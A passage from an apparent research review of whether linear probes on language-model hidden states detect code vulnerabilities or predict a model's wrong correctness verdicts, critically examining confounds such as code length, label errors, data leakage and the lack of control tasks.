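The improvement is large on BigVul, an older dataset, and small on PrimeVul. On PreciseBugs, where the test code is newer than the training code, the best MCC among four models was 0.12. SAGE reached 95% of its peak performance with about 220 features. Shan and colleagues do not report which features respond to which vulnerability class, so they may be general signs of risky code.

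Their explanation for the weakness of ordinary detectors is that the model's other information drowns out the vulnerability signal. In deep layers, the difference between the average vulnerable and average safe hidden state is less than 5% as large as the overall average. That comparison is not very informative, because the overall average is the same for every function and a classifier can simply subtract it. Their other measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), is more useful:

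SNR = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

In the invented example above, the SNR is 0.55² / 2.23 ≈ 0.14. For bell curves, AUROC is Φ(√SNR), which gives 0.64 as before. SAGE raised the SNR 12.7-fold on PreciseBugs in CodeLlama 7B. The same increase would lift the example's AUROC to about 0.9. Since the MCC on PreciseBugs was so low, either the initial SNR was far smaller than in the example or the gain did not carry over to new code.

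Classifier scores on ordinary bugs can easily mislead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. The best F1 was 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on bugs that researchers had inserted into HumanEval. Flagging every function as buggy would also give 0.67. The 0.89 comes from a dataset of only 90 bugs, with a fifth held out for testing. The classifiers used the features that changed most, in either direction, between the buggy and fixed versions, which may favour features that react to any edit. The researchers also note that sparse autoencoders can find features that look just as interpretable in models with random, untrained weights.

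Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict whether Gemma 2 2B is about to write a correct program. The best feature for predicting errors had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.50 for the best feature for predicting correct code. They conclude that the model represents errors more reliably than correctness. But both features had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Judging from their other percentages, roughly 70% of the programs were wrong, so calling every program wrong would also give an F1 of about 0.82.

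## Is the probe reading the flaw or something that comes with it?

The best-controlled experiment so far suggests that probes largely detect the code that a fix adds, such as a bounds check, which is related to the flaw but isn't the same thing. A confound is a property that correlates with the label and so lets a probe succeed without detecting the flaw. Length, duplicated code, wrong labels and simple counts of variables can all act as confounds, and researchers have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others.

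### Length

Fixes usually make a function longer. The fixed version is longer in 87.5% of the 1,000 C and C++ pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, so a rule that labels the shorter version vulnerable ranks that share of pairs correctly. (Their main text reports 91% for this rule, but the pair counts in their appendix support 87.5%.) Probes on all 67 models did worse, ranking 76% to 83% of pairs correctly at the best layer.

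A probe that averages hidden states over tokens could easily pick up length. To test this, Cichoń and Dmitruk took the probe they had trained on all pairs and scored it on groups of pairs with different gaps in length. They did the same for their word-count (tf-idf) classifier.

| Pairs | Number | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by under 5% | 564 | 64% | 72–83%, median 78% |
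| Lengths differ by 5% to 20% | 319 | 85% | 80–89% |
| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 85% | about 85% |
| Vulnerable version is longer (overlaps with the rows above) | 125 | 45% | 41–64%, median 55% |

The probe outperforms word counts only on pairs of nearly equal length, so Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that it uses content that length does not explain.

The 564 matched pairs support this less firmly than they seem to. Only 125 of all 1,000 pairs have a longer vulnerable version, so at least 439 of the 564 have a longer fixed version, assuming the same measure of length throughout. Guessing that the shorter version is the vulnerable one would then be right for at least 78% of them, which is the probe's median score. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that length alone scores only 50% on these pairs, but they count gaps under 5% as no gap.

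The 125 pairs in the last row are better evidence, because a probe that detected only length would get nearly all of them wrong. The median probe got 55% right. Given its overall score, it must have ranked about 85% of the remaining pairs correctly. Averaging the two rates, so that longer and shorter fixes count equally, gives about 70%. The same calculation gives about 61% for word counts and exactly 50% for the length rule. The probe seems to detect something besides length, but 70% is probably a fairer score for it than 80%.

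### Code that fixes add

The fixes in those 125 pairs removed code. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 55% is about 46% to 64%, so the probe may be no better than guessing. Cichoń and Dmitruk infer that the probe responds to code that patches add, such as the extra comparison in `get_value`. That response would reflect a regularity in the dataset as much as a property of the model.

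Code length is another possible explanation. The probe tends to give longer code a somewhat lower vulnerability score (the correlation within pairs is −0.33, against −0.59 for word counts). When a fix removes code, the vulnerable version is longer, so this tendency lowers its score relative to the fixed version and could cancel a real signal from the flaw. Training a probe on equal numbers of longer and shorter fixes would help separate the two explanations. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that they did not train a probe on length-matched pairs alone.

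Whether the probe reads the flaw or something that comes with it, we can learn little about a particular model's verdicts from the probe's accuracy. That accuracy varied by only about 8 points across the 67 models, while the net scores of the open models' verdicts ranged from −3 to 22 points.

Lbath and Amini argue that REVA captures the vulnerability itself, because it reverses fewer pairs than a reasoning agent does and usually classifies both versions correctly in more of them. This is good evidence that REVA does not rely on features both versions share, such as the project's style. But the comparison does not rule out features that appear in only one version, such as a new check or a few extra lines. They also report that three static analysers were at chance on the same functions (51% accuracy), so REVA is not just reproducing those tools' warnings.

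### Removing length by regression

The length confound is reversed in the main dataset of Melo and colleagues, where vulnerable versions are longer on average. This doesn't strictly contradict the 87.5% figure, since a few fixes that delete large blocks can affect the average more than many that add a line. But a probe that relied on length might learn opposite rules from these two collections of C code, and training it on one and testing it on the other would reveal that reliance.

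Melo and colleagues correct for length by regression. For each number *hⱼ* in the hidden state, regression finds the straight line that best predicts it from the length ℓ, and subtracts the prediction:

*rⱼ* = *hⱼ* − (*aⱼ* + *bⱼ*ℓ)

A linear probe trained on the remainders *rⱼ* cannot use a linear effect of length. This correction barely changed AUROC for recognising vulnerable code (see the previous section).

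Their correction of the ranking direction is harder to accept. They describe fitting the regression separately for vulnerable and fixed functions. With the usual intercept *aⱼ*, the residuals in each group average zero, so the direction, which is the difference between the two averages, becomes zero. Fitting the groups separately also puts information about the label into the corrected data. They may have done something slightly different, but the procedure as described gives only weak evidence that the direction survives the correction.

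*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) has a more convincing result for a related task, predicting from the prompt whether a model will solve a programming problem. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.842 after controlling for prompt length by regression, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

Regression can also remove too much. If the flaw is a missing check, adding the check makes the fixed version longer, so subtracting the effect of length removes some of the evidence of the flaw.

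### Leakage between training and test data

If a probe trains on code closely related to the test functions, its score partly measures memorization. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found that 17% to 99% of the entries in four datasets were duplicates. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) retrained detectors from several published studies after removing duplicates and concluded that the studies had overestimated performance.

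Splitting a pair between training and test data also distorts a probe's score. Melo and colleagues compared ordinary folds with folds that keep pairs together. They report AUROC gains of 0.055 for a probe on the last token and 0.016 for one on the average token, apparently from keeping pairs together.

Leakage between projects seems to matter less, at least on PrimeVul, where REVA lost under 3 points when Lbath and Amini separated the projects. Choosing REVA's layers without looking at the evaluation data changed accuracy by less than half a point. Yu and colleagues and Sternfeld and colleagues split their data randomly, so their results don't rule out an effect from leakage between projects.

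Testing a probe on separate folds does not control for what was in the language model's own training data. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that most of their benchmarks were public before any of the models they evaluated came out. The fixed version of a function stays in the repository, so it may appear more often in the training data, and a probe could perhaps detect the model's familiarity with it. This is speculation, but Lbath and Amini plan a suitable test on vulnerabilities disclosed after each model's training data ends.

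### Wrong labels

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) measured how often the label "vulnerable" is wrong in three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading 100 functions with that label from each dataset, alongside their fixes. They judged the label correct for 39% of the functions from BigVul, 47% from Devign and 65% from DiverseVul.

In BigVul and DiverseVul, structural changes caused the most labeling errors. For example, if the fix for a buffer overflow adds a size parameter to a function, every caller must pass the size, and the dataset labels the callers vulnerable too because the fix changed them. In Devign, the main cause was commits that mentioned security-related words but did not fix a vulnerability.

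Random labeling errors lower a probe's score. If 10% of pairs contain no real flaw and the probe can only guess on them, it scores 95% on average even if it ranks every other pair correctly. Labeling errors that follow a pattern can raise the score instead. For example, when a fix adds a size argument to a function, the function's callers change too and can be labeled "fixed" although they never had a flaw. A probe could learn that the extra argument means "fixed" and match the labels on all those callers.

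The risk is greatest with older datasets such as BigVul and DiverseVul. *LPASS* (2025) relies on both, as well as PrimeVul, when it uses linear probes to decide how many layers to cut from a model before fine-tuning it as a vulnerability detector. PrimeVul has better labels, and half of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs come from vulnerabilities that researchers had reproduced by running the code.

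### Functions that are vulnerable only in context

Risse and colleagues also found that the text of a function was not enough to show that it was vulnerable for any of the 151 functions with a correct label. The answer usually depended on what another function does or on which arguments the callers pass. For example, one function in TensorFlow Lite divides by `num_splits` and crashes if that is zero, but only the calling code shows whether it can be zero. They then took 90 functions labelled secure and devised contexts that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

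One paper concludes that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores of vulnerability detectors. This seems too strong. A missing check is evidence of a vulnerability even when it isn't proof, so it is reasonable for a detector to use it.

Context also matters less when ranking a pair. The fixed `get_value` is at least as safe as the original whatever its callers do, so a reader can rank the two versions without seeing the callers. To classify the original alone, the reader has to see them, which may be another reason probes rank pairs so much better than they classify single functions.

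### Word counts and code metrics

If a classifier that ignores the structure of the code does as well as a language model, the language model's score is not evidence that it understands the flaw. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone and compared it with the best published detectors:

| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | F1, word counts | F1, best published |
|---|---|---|---|
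| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On Devign, flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.65, so neither score there is impressive. The BigVul result is more informative because so few of its functions are labeled vulnerable. Shan and colleagues' sparse autoencoders did far better on BigVul than on PrimeVul, and such shortcuts may be part of the reason. On DiverseVul, word counts did much worse than the best detector.

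Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues ran a similar test in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. Their classifier used 23 code metrics for each function, such as the number of loops, pointer operations and local variables, and matched the best fine-tuned model on PrimeVul. A classifier using only the number of local variables reached over 90% of the full classifier's F1.

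Hidden states contain these metrics too. For UniXcoder, the best of the fine-tuned models, a linear regression on the hidden states explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of a function's syntax tree size. Adding the metrics to the models' hidden states changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. A probe that separates vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones could therefore just be measuring complexity.

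Weissberg and colleagues also argue that some models causally depend on the metrics. They applied earlier and later commits to each function and tested how well the changes in its metrics predicted the changes in the model's output. The metrics explained 25% to 42% of the variation for three models with 125 million parameters, but almost none for two with about 7 billion. A real commit changes what the code does as well as its metrics, so the results for the smaller models don't isolate the effect of the metrics. Most probe studies use models closer in size to the larger two, which showed no sign of depending on these metrics.

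Pairing each vulnerable function with its fix removes much of this problem, because the two have nearly the same number of variables and loops. But a typical fix adds an `if` with no `else`, and perhaps an early `return`, and two of the 23 metrics count these. A metrics classifier trained on pairs would be a useful baseline for probes and would take little compute.

### Control tasks and selectivity

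A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be a verb. A probe can only learn these labels by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

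selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained several probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task but memorises much better, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

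Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes ranked 42% to 50% of pairs correctly. This is some evidence against leaks in their procedure, but shuffling labels isn't a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense. A random label for one function doesn't help predict the label of another, so even a probe that memorised every training label would score at chance. A control task needs to assign random labels according to a feature that recurs in the test data, such as length or the name of a called function.

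Melo and colleagues say their experiments within one language and within one vulnerability class meet the requirement for control tasks "by construction". Holding the language fixed removes a confound, but without random labels there is no control score to subtract from the probe's score.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests how to design a control. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly, and a state's position in the reasoning is a confound. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps any link between position and label but breaks any other link between states and labels.

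Vulnerability researchers could do the same by shuffling labels within bands of similar length. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.65 with the real labels and 0.60 with the shuffled ones. Its selectivity is the difference, 0.05, and the other 0.10 of its 0.15 lead over guessing comes from length.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that low selectivity does not always mean a probe is too powerful, because hidden states can already contain the information a control task needs, such as which word is present. Its own probe reached 74% on randomly tagged words. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The objection matters less when the aim is to find a confound such as length, because it is then useful to know that a probe can easily read it.

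Control tasks work on code. *TypeProbe* (2026) reports selectivity for probes that recover data types from two code models. Selectivity fell when misleading names replaced the originals in the code, so the probes relied partly on names. A vulnerability probe could do the same if, for example, fixed code often calls functions with "safe" or "check" in their names.

### Untrained networks and description length

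The hidden states of a network with random weights still depend on the tokens, their order and the length of the code, so probing them shows how accurate a probe can be without anything the model learned. *EigenNoise* (2022) notes that random representations sometimes match trained ones on probe accuracy, so it uses description length instead.

Description length measures how easily a probe learns the labels as well as how accurate it becomes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) introduced it for probes and found it more informative and stable than accuracy. In the online version, which *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes, the probe predicts each label before training on it, and pays a cost in bits according to how little probability it gave the right answer:

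*L* = −Σₜ log₂ *p*(*yₜ* | *hₜ*, θₜ₋₁)

Here *yₜ* is the label of example *t*, *hₜ* is its hidden state, and θₜ₋₁ is the probe as trained on the earlier examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable. Encoding each label takes 1 bit if the probe is guessing and 0.32 bits if it gives the right label a probability of 80%. A probe that guesses for the first 100 functions and then reaches 80% needs about 390 bits in total, while one that guesses for the first 600 needs about 729. Both end up equally good, but the first has a lower total because it needs far fewer functions to get there.

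A probe that relies on a confound can also have a short description length. For example, input length is easy to read from averaged hidden states, so a probe that relies on it would learn quickly. Description length is most useful for comparing the trained model with an untrained one, or hidden states before and after removing information about input length.

### Which controls the vulnerability studies used

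The table covers four studies that probed for vulnerabilities. A dash means that the study does not report the control.

| Control | Cichoń and Dmitruk | Melo and colleagues | Wiryadi | Lbath and Amini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept together | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Projects kept apart | yes | – | yes | in a separate check |
| Length | matched pairs | regression | – | – |
| Text-only classifier | word counts | – | – | – |
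| Shuffled labels | yes | – | – | – |
| Control task with selectivity | – | – | – | – |
| Untrained network | – | – | – | – |
| Description length | – | – | – | – |

Wiryadi and Melo and colleagues also tested on vulnerability classes absent from training. This guards against a probe that recognizes only one class's typical fix, but not against one that relies on the general tendency of fixes to add code.

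### How a confound can create a false difference between classes

Programmers fix different classes of flaw in different ways. They usually repair an out-of-bounds read by adding a check, as in `get_value`. They often repair an SQL injection by changing how an existing call receives its input:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)       # vulnerable
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = %s", (user_id,))   # fixed
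```

The fixed line passes `user_id` separately from the command, so the database always treats it as data. The fix adds no check for a probe to detect.

Suppose a probe ranks 85% of pairs correctly when the fix adds a check and 55% when it doesn't, in every vulnerability class. These figures are close to those for longer and shorter fixes in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data. The shares of each kind of fix below are invented.

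| | Out-of-bounds read | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that add a check | 90% | 30% |
| Other fixes | 10% | 70% |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 82% | 64% |

The probe scores 18 points higher on out-of-bounds reads than on SQL injection entirely because programmers repair the two flaws differently. For each kind of fix, the probe does equally well on both classes, so the gap is not evidence that the model represents SQL injection poorly or will misjudge it more often.

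Differences in how flaws are fixed may explain why Melo and colleagues' directions transferred less well between injection flaws and other families. If memory-safety fixes mostly add checks and injection fixes mostly change calls, a direction that detects added checks would transfer poorly even if the model represented both kinds of flaw equally well. Melo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

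Comparing classes separately for each kind of fix would remove the false difference, but it would need far more data. Only an eighth of the fixes in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data removed code. At that rate, a class with 50 pairs would have about six such fixes, too few to show whether the probe works on them.

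## Can hidden states predict whether a particular verdict is wrong?

When models judge functional correctness (whether a program does what its task requires), their hidden states predict wrong verdicts moderately well on familiar kinds of task but little better than chance on a new benchmark. Nobody appears to have published the same test for vulnerability verdicts. The nearest studies either concern functional correctness or predict errors in vulnerability verdicts from output probabilities alone.

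### A different label for the same hidden states

The probes in the previous sections learned to predict the code's label. To predict errors, researchers keep the hidden states but replace that label with whether the model's verdict is correct. In Campos and colleagues' work, the verdict is a Yes or No answer to whether a program is correct. In the table, 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

| Program | Model's answer | Program correctness | Verdict correctness | Counterpart for vulnerabilities |
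|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes its tests | Yes | 1 | 1 | safe function cleared |
| passes its tests | No | 1 | 0 | false alarm |
| fails a test | Yes | 0 | 0 | missed flaw |
| fails a test | No | 0 | 1 | flaw flagged |

The two targets, whether the verdict is right and whether the code is flawed, are identical when the model answers Yes and opposite when it answers No. If an error predictor correctly judges 80% of verdicts, reversing every verdict it calls wrong produces a flaw detector with 80% accuracy, because each resulting verdict is right exactly when the predictor was. No such detector exists for PrimeVul's pairs, where REVA's probe reaches 60%, so predicting all of a model's errors there is as hard as detecting the flaws. An error predictor could still be useful if it picked out a smaller group of verdicts that are nearly always wrong.

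### Finding the part of the hidden state that sets the verdict

Campos and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten solutions to each programming problem and then judge their own solutions in one word. Averaged over passing and failing programs, the models' verdicts were right 57% to 74% of the time.

The study compares six predictors. Two of them, a PCA direction and a measure of agreement between sampled solutions, are used only to predict whether programs work. The simplest of the other four is output confidence, which is the probability the model gave its own answer and requires no labelled examples. Another, the plain probe, is a logistic regression trained to predict whether a verdict is correct from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

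The last two predictors rely on interchange interventions, in which researchers copy part of the hidden state from one run of the model (the source) into another (the base) and let the base run continue. Suppose the base has the hidden state (2, 5, 1) and the source has (−3, 4, 7). Copying only the first number gives (−3, 5, 1). If the base's answer then changes from Yes to No, matching the source's, the first number can control the verdict.

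In a real model the verdict is rarely in a single number, so the method learns where to look. It finds six perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, and replaces only the part of the hidden state that lies along them:

*h*_new = *h*_base + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base)

Training adjusts *R* until the base run adopts the source's verdict, using only programs that the model judged correctly. The idea is that a model that judges well does so through some systematic mechanism, and that its verdict deserves less trust when this mechanism gives no clear result.

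The value probe estimates the probability *p* that the six resulting numbers encode a Yes. Its confidence score is |*p* − ½|, which is high when the verdict is clearly a Yes or clearly a No. Counterfactual simulation copies the six numbers into 16 other runs and measures how strongly the outputs of those runs shift toward the verdict. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduces both methods and reports that counterfactual simulation raised average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods when natural-language inputs changed.

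### New languages and new benchmarks

Campos and colleagues trained a predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on different problems in another. They also trained on one benchmark and tested on another, using LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a verdict is correct.

| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
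|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder, plain probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss, plain probe | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
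| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the value probe still scores 0.09 higher than confidence when tested on a new language. It also beats the better of confidence and the plain probe by 0.04 on average, with a 95% margin of 0.02. On gpt-oss, neither intervention-based method is significantly better than the plain probe. No predictor is reliable when transferred between benchmarks. All three trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder score below 0.5 when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

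The gain on Qwen3-Coder comes from the learned directions. The value probe on those directions does as well as counterfactual simulation without intervening at test time, while value probes on six random directions reach only 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language.

However, directions that control a verdict do not necessarily predict whether it is right. In some gpt-oss layers, copying the six numbers produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but the value probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than random directions. This makes sense because copying would transfer a confident wrong verdict between runs just as well as a right one.

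### What the verdict alone predicts

Some of the higher scores may simply reflect that the model's acceptances are right more often than its rejections. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss's programs pass their tests, but the model accepts only 45% of them. Together with its balanced accuracy, these shares imply that its acceptances are right 89% of the time and its rejections 27%. A rule that predicts every acceptance is right and every rejection is wrong would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81 without using any information about the program, compared with 0.83 for the plain probe.

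On BigCodeBench, the same model's acceptances are right 59% of the time and its rejections 64%, so the rule drops to 0.47. The plain probe drops to 0.48.

Campos and colleagues don't report this baseline, and the shares come from only one of their three divisions of the data, so the close match is partly luck. But the match suggests that the gpt-oss probe mostly detects which answer the model is about to give. Across the three programming languages, the rule averages about 0.70 for gpt-oss, which no trained predictor beats in a new language. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-Coder, whose rejections are its more reliable verdicts. A rule that treats them as correct averages about 0.62, well below the value probe's 0.73.

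The same effect could produce very high scores on vulnerability data. Suppose that 3% of functions are vulnerable, as in PrimeVul, and that a model flags half of all functions at random. About 97% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 3% of its other verdicts, so the verdict alone would predict its errors with an AUROC of 0.97. If the data had equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, the AUROC would be 0.5. Error predictors for vulnerability verdicts therefore need to be evaluated on balanced data, or scored separately on flagged and cleared functions.

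### Hard problems and wrong verdicts

A predictor can also score well by recognising problems on which the model does badly. To test for this, Campos and colleagues calculated AUROC by comparing only verdicts on solutions to the same problem. In a new language, all three trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 on this measure, so the value probe's overall lead comes mainly from identifying problems that the model judges unreliably.

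A predictor that only recognises difficult code would help very little in the paired test. When a model flags both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function, as GPT-5.2 usually does, exactly one verdict is wrong, but the predictor will give both nearly the same score. To identify the wrong one, it would have to tell which version is vulnerable, which is the task the model failed.

Studies of code generation show how much a problem statement reveals by itself. When Campos and colleagues probed Qwen3-Coder at the end of the problem statement, before it had written any code, they could predict whether its program would pass with an AUROC of 0.89. Probing the model while it judged the finished program gave the same figure. (For gpt-oss the finished program did help, raising AUROC from 0.72 to 0.85.)

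Di Cicco found a similar result in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, using a model with 4 billion parameters and 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, not far above the 0.842 that remained after the correction for prompt length. The study has no baseline that uses the words of the prompt, and such a baseline can be strong. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted whether at least one of five attempts at a LiveCodeBench problem would succeed:

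| Model | Linear probe | Word counts | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that longer reasoning makes failures harder to predict in advance. On maths problems, switching gpt-oss-20b from low to high reasoning raised its success rate from 87% to 92% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. An MLP probe still reached 0.76, so some of the signal may remain in a form that the linear probe misses. The errors of a vulnerability detector that reasons at length may also be hard to predict in advance, since much of what determines its verdict happens after the prompt ends.

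Probes applied to finished code are also less accurate on new benchmarks. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) introduced OPENIA in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*. It applies a small neural network to the hidden state of the last generated token. OPENIA correctly judged 73% to 79% of programs for new tasks from a benchmark it had trained on. When they trained it on one set of short Python problems (MBPP) and tested it on another (HumanEval), its accuracy was 56% to 69%. For two of the five models, calling every program correct would have been more accurate. o4-mini, a separate reasoning model from OpenAI, correctly judged 93% to 97% of programs on HumanEval, but that benchmark is old and public, so o4-mini may have trained on its solutions.

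*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench and weaker results on tasks closer to real software projects. Klassert also used probes to rank the lines of programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the top three lines included a faulty one 81% of the time. This ranking might help a reviewer who already distrusts a program, but it doesn't address the harder problem of deciding which programs to distrust.

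### Probes that follow the model's own opinion

A probe trained to recognise correct answers may instead detect whether the model judges an answer correct. Correctness and the model's judgement usually coincide, so ordinary test data can't show which one the probe detects. To separate them, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about maths and films, then asked each model whether its own answer was right. Lu read the hidden states at the end of the answer, before asking for this judgement, and concentrated on the model's misjudgements, which are right answers that it rejects and wrong answers that it accepts.

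A direction that tracks correctness should score right answers that the model rejected higher than wrong answers that it accepted. Lu fitted a mean-difference direction on correctness labels alone, using one subject, and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction scored the accepted wrong answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

Lu then fitted one direction for the model's opinion and another for correctness. On conflicting cases in the other subject, the opinion direction predicted opinion with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44. Every accepted answer in these cases is wrong, so any trace of opinion in the correctness direction raises the scores of wrong answers. The low AUROCs therefore don't mean that models represent correctness backwards.

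The study covers only confident judgements and simple directions, so a probe trained on the model's errors might do better. But it weakens the case for flagging a verdict as suspect whenever a correctness probe disagrees with it. If the probe tracks the model's judgement rather than the truth, it will agree with the model's wrong verdicts too.

Vulnerability probes may be less prone to this. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe ranked most pairs correctly in models whose yes/no logits were near chance, so it cannot simply be detecting the verdict. Lu's test would be easy to repeat on their data by checking whether the probe gives higher vulnerability scores to the vulnerable functions that a model cleared or to the fixed functions that it flagged.

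### Do hidden states add to what the output shows?

A probe requires access to the model's internals, so it should also beat a predictor that uses everything available without them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measure this as a gain:

gain = AUROC(output information + hidden states) − AUROC(output information)

Their output information combines the answer, its length and format, its wording, the model's confidence, the consistency of repeated answers, and the text of the question. They tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on security knowledge. In one task, the model had to name a CWE class or attack technique from a description, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other. On multiple-choice questions, adding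 them raised it by 0.03 and 0.06.

The gains in the first task are tiny partly because the identifier that the model named already predicted errors well by itself, with an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the models. A one-word verdict contains much less information, so hidden states could add more in vulnerability detection. The equivalent baseline would combine the verdict, its probability, and the text and length of the function. Campos and colleagues compare their probes with the model's confidence but do not combine the two.

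### Errors in vulnerability verdicts

The closest work on vulnerabilities uses output scores. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Rathnasuriya and Yang fine-tuned seven models on Devign, and the models classified 60% to 64% of functions correctly. The researchers then tested 13 measures of uncertainty for selective prediction, in which a system accepts the most certain verdicts and passes the rest to a person. Even the better measures did little to separate right from wrong among the most confident verdicts, which such a system would accept. In *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026), the same researchers report that few of 16 measures support reliable abstention across several coding tasks, including vulnerability detection.

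Standard corrections to the scores did not reliably help. They are meant to calibrate the scores, so that verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every uncertainty score by the same number. This can make the scores better calibrated on average, but it doesn't change their order, so the same verdicts still rank as the most uncertain.

Devign is also a poor dataset for this purpose because so many of its "vulnerable" labels are wrong. If a model correctly judges a function safe but Devign labels it vulnerable, the correct verdict counts as an error, and the error predictor learns from that mistake. A probe trained on such labels to predict whether a verdict is correct would have the same problem.

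Finally, a model may not give the same verdict twice. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* ran 50 models ten times each on 50 known vulnerabilities, chosen because models detect them on some runs and miss them on others. On average, the best model found about 27 of the 50 in a single pass. With a fixed prompt, the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same on every run, so a probe that reads it before the model starts to reason can at best predict how often the model will miss a flaw, not whether it will miss the flaw on a given run.

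## Can probes forecast which classes a model will get wrong?

No published study appears to have tested whether probes can forecast which vulnerability classes a language model will misjudge most. The closest studies either predict when a model will write insecure code or use probes to estimate a detector's overall performance. One study measured probe accuracy and verdict accuracy on the same nine classes, and its data show no consistent relation between the two.

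### Predicting insecure code before the model writes it

Sternfeld and colleagues made small edits to the prompts of programming tasks from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether each program works and is secure. They tried 18 edits per token, so a prompt of 100 to 146 tokens yields roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions. In one Python task, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder.

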